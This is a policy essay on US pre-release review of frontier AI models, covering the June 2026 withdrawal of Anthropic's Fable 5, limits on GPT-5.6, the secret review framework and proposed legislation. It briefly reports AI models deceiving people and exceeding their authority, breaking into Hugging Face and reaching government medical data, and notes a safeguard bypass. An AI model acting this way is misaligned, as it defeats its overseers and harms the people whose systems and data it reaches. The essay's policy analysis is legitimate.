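The government's concern was hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting companies release models only after they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on the blog Out of Control, quotes this remark and the reply from Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who promised to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

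Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. Accounts conflict on what the shelved draft contained. The Next Web reported that it included a compulsory 90-day review before release, but Lennett (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that it was nearly identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June.

The signed text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else so they can strengthen their defences.

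The 30 days end when the developer first gives the model to those partners, which may be well before general release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so officials could get much less. The classified tests cover only hacking, so a chatbot that fed people's delusions or helped somebody grow a dangerous virus would not be a covered model unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

| 2026 | What happened |
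|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models |
| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls |
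| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reported that OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 broadly |
| 31 July | Officials dated the finished framework, which they have not published |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had told the government several times when it would release Fable. Officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

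Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull it. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

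Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad. American rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The letter covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The letter therefore led to a recall, although nobody in government had declared the models unsafe for Americans.

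The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

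Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the public has not seen Amazon's report. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read it at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi, taking Fable away prevents little harm of that kind. The government's better argument is that a bypass found within two days suggested worse ones might follow, giving attackers access to Mythos's full abilities. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. These concerns might justify a short pause while somebody checked, but they are a poor reason for refusing to tell Anthropic what the problem was.

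Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, which makes the original withdrawal harder to understand. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

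### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month and planned to release it to everyone. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps good tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

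Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. The government also limited the other two models, one of which OpenAI had designed mainly to be fast and cheap. Twelve days later, the government let OpenAI go ahead. Officials published no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review found a fault.

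Commentators with very different politics concluded that the voluntary scheme was compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A company in that position may agree to a request without being threatened.

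Just Security, a law and policy journal, had expected the courts to stop any compulsory permit scheme, since the order invokes no statute that would allow one. But the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports, and Anthropic complied the same evening and then negotiated. The episode lasted less than three weeks, so a legal challenge would have had to move very fast to affect the outcome. In June 2026 the American government blocked products without having any required tests, which is only half of what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation.

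### What the government keeps secret

The White House finished its framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. The government refused to hand them over despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

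The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list, which covers 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long
- a draft executive order from May, with discussion of the government's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model

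The first of those messages predates the framework by more than a month, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules. The reasons they gave for secrecy include "grave damage to national security" and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, and a hacker could use them to learn which attacks worry the government most. But officials could publish the deadlines, the kinds of evidence they consider and how to contest a decision without revealing the questions.

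The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly clears one party's national committee for early access before an election and refuses the other's. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders have no way to rule it out. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American developers could lose the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable's safeguards before release.

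### The cost of waiting for permission

The essay Out of Control argues against required approval largely by pointing to the FDA's delays. The agency approved propranolol, an early beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving such drugs cause thousands of deaths a year. AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, and they have so many uses that holding one back could slow progress across the economy.

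The effect of a review depends heavily on its length. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 per cent of such a model's life, and the 90 days reported for the shelved draft would take up 20 to 30 per cent. The delays of 2026 were short, and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, so most people only had to use a slightly worse model for a while. The events therefore give little support to the claim that any required review does more harm than good, but they do not refute it, because nobody has identified an attack that the June restrictions prevented.

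The essay also predicts that approval would favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) supports this, reporting that big companies have read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, though publishing its seven pages would remove most of that advantage. The June restrictions fell on two of the largest developers, and a rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would spare nearly every start-up. However, a list of 20 approved companies clearly disadvantages small customers.

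The writers object on constitutional grounds that approval resembles a prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it reaches anyone. American courts are very suspicious of such restraints. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building the constitutional protections into any licensing law either way. That seems wise, since Congress would otherwise have to guess how the courts will decide.

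### Published rules and a right of appeal

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes drug-style approval, but it considers current practice worse in some ways. The FDA works under a statute, decides on technical grounds and gives reasons that a company can challenge. Anthropic had to recover its models through private talks, and the public learned about Amazon's report from the press.

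The events support Cato almost completely on procedure but are more ambiguous on standards. In June an official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set, yet two weeks later the government limited GPT-5.6. Officials may have been applying the same bar both times, although the decision looks arbitrary. OpenAI had reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. Nobody can check whether the bar was the same because officials have not published it.

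Cato suspects that the government uses such powers to punish companies it dislikes. The suspicion is understandable, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February. The limits on OpenAI are some evidence against it, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional vote to overrule it. If such an order lapsed after seven days unless officials gave a judge written reasons, the government could have acted on Amazon's call just as quickly, but it would have had to give those reasons by 19 June or let Fable return.

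### Who would decide

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls on Congress to require a review of every frontier model before release and to bar any model that fails. He suggests that CAISI could do the reviews, but says it needs at least $100 million a year, up from $15 million now. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, which AI companies would pay.

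Neither choice would necessarily have prevented the Fable episode. The government had already helped test the model's safeguards, but the officials who reacted to Amazon's report had taken no part in those tests, according to Sexton. A law would therefore have to specify whether a model that passes review can still be withdrawn, who can withdraw it and on what evidence. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls, so it could hardly overrule the commerce secretary. Sexton acknowledges that giving release decisions to the executive branch opens them to White House interference.

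Private auditors would be more independent of the president but less independent of the companies. An auditor that depends on OpenAI's fees would face the same kind of pressure as the Boeing employees who approved much of the 737 MAX. A public body could assign auditors and set their pay, so that a company cannot choose a lenient one.

Bills in Congress don't go as far as Sexton wants. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can then suspend the model, even during development. But as of August, neither text required anyone to decide before a release whether to block it. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, also deals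 with restricting models that companies have already built.

Jackson argued in *Transformer* that governments should make decisions like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because he feared that the next company would choose differently. He named Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as trailing companies with strong reasons to rush. This concern is about other companies, so OpenAI's decision to cancel its own model does not resolve it. But government review would help only if officials tested for the right faults. OpenAI cancelled the model because it deceived people and exceeded its authority, whereas the tests in Trump's order measure how well a model can hack, so officials relying on those tests alone might have allowed its release.

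### Disclosure in California and Europe

California and the European Union require large developers to examine their models and report what they find, but not to get permission before release. The table lists the main duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

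| | California | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release | Assess serious risks and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Use outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
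| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | No approval beforehand, but the European Commission can ask for a model's restriction or recall and fine a company that refuses |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most of the harms in the ChatGPT lawsuits would fall far below that threshold. The law also would not have helped officials who wanted to stop Fable. It does give outsiders a written account of a developer's tests, which the federal framework does not.

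A disclosure law works only if customers, journalists or investors read the report and care about what it contains. The prospect of their reaction may discourage a company from skipping an obvious test, but it is unlikely to stop a company that honestly reports a serious risk and decides to accept it.

### Where review breaks down

Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within days. If testers spent 5,000 hours and a million people then used the model for one hour each, the public would have spent 200 times as long with it. A month of government testing would not change that ratio much, and it could not reveal a harm that appears as slowly as Vioxx's did. Any review before release therefore has to come with a power to act after release, and that power should be used more carefully than it was in June.

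Models from other countries limit what a national review can achieve. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warns that restrictions on American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory. The June order on Fable cut off users in allied countries too, and some presumably tried other models. Still, if the best American model is six months ahead at hacking, delaying its release gives defenders up to six months to repair their systems with its help. An official gave Axios much the same reason for reviewing models at Mythos's level. The benefit disappears once a rival catches up, so an open-ended restriction would be hard to justify this way.

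A larger gap is that the framework reportedly covers only models whose developers keep their code private (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). If so, models with published weights escape review even though, unlike private models, they can't be withdrawn after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints. The alternative is to review the weights before publication, but *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

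Review also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that federal systems full of sensitive details about models could attract hackers. A government that examines the most dangerous models has to protect what it learns at least as well as the developers do.

METR's objection to tests timed for the public launch also applies to government review. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research model with no planned release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. Strict release rules could also encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves for longer. The export controls on Anthropic did apply inside the company, but they restricted access by nationality and left American staff free to use the same model for anything.

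California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials at least know that the assessments were done. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory reporting of serious incidents, a power to investigate them, and more visibility into internal deployment. Jackson gives the example of OpenAI's agents getting into Australian government medical data, which the company apparently did not tell officials there about for weeks.
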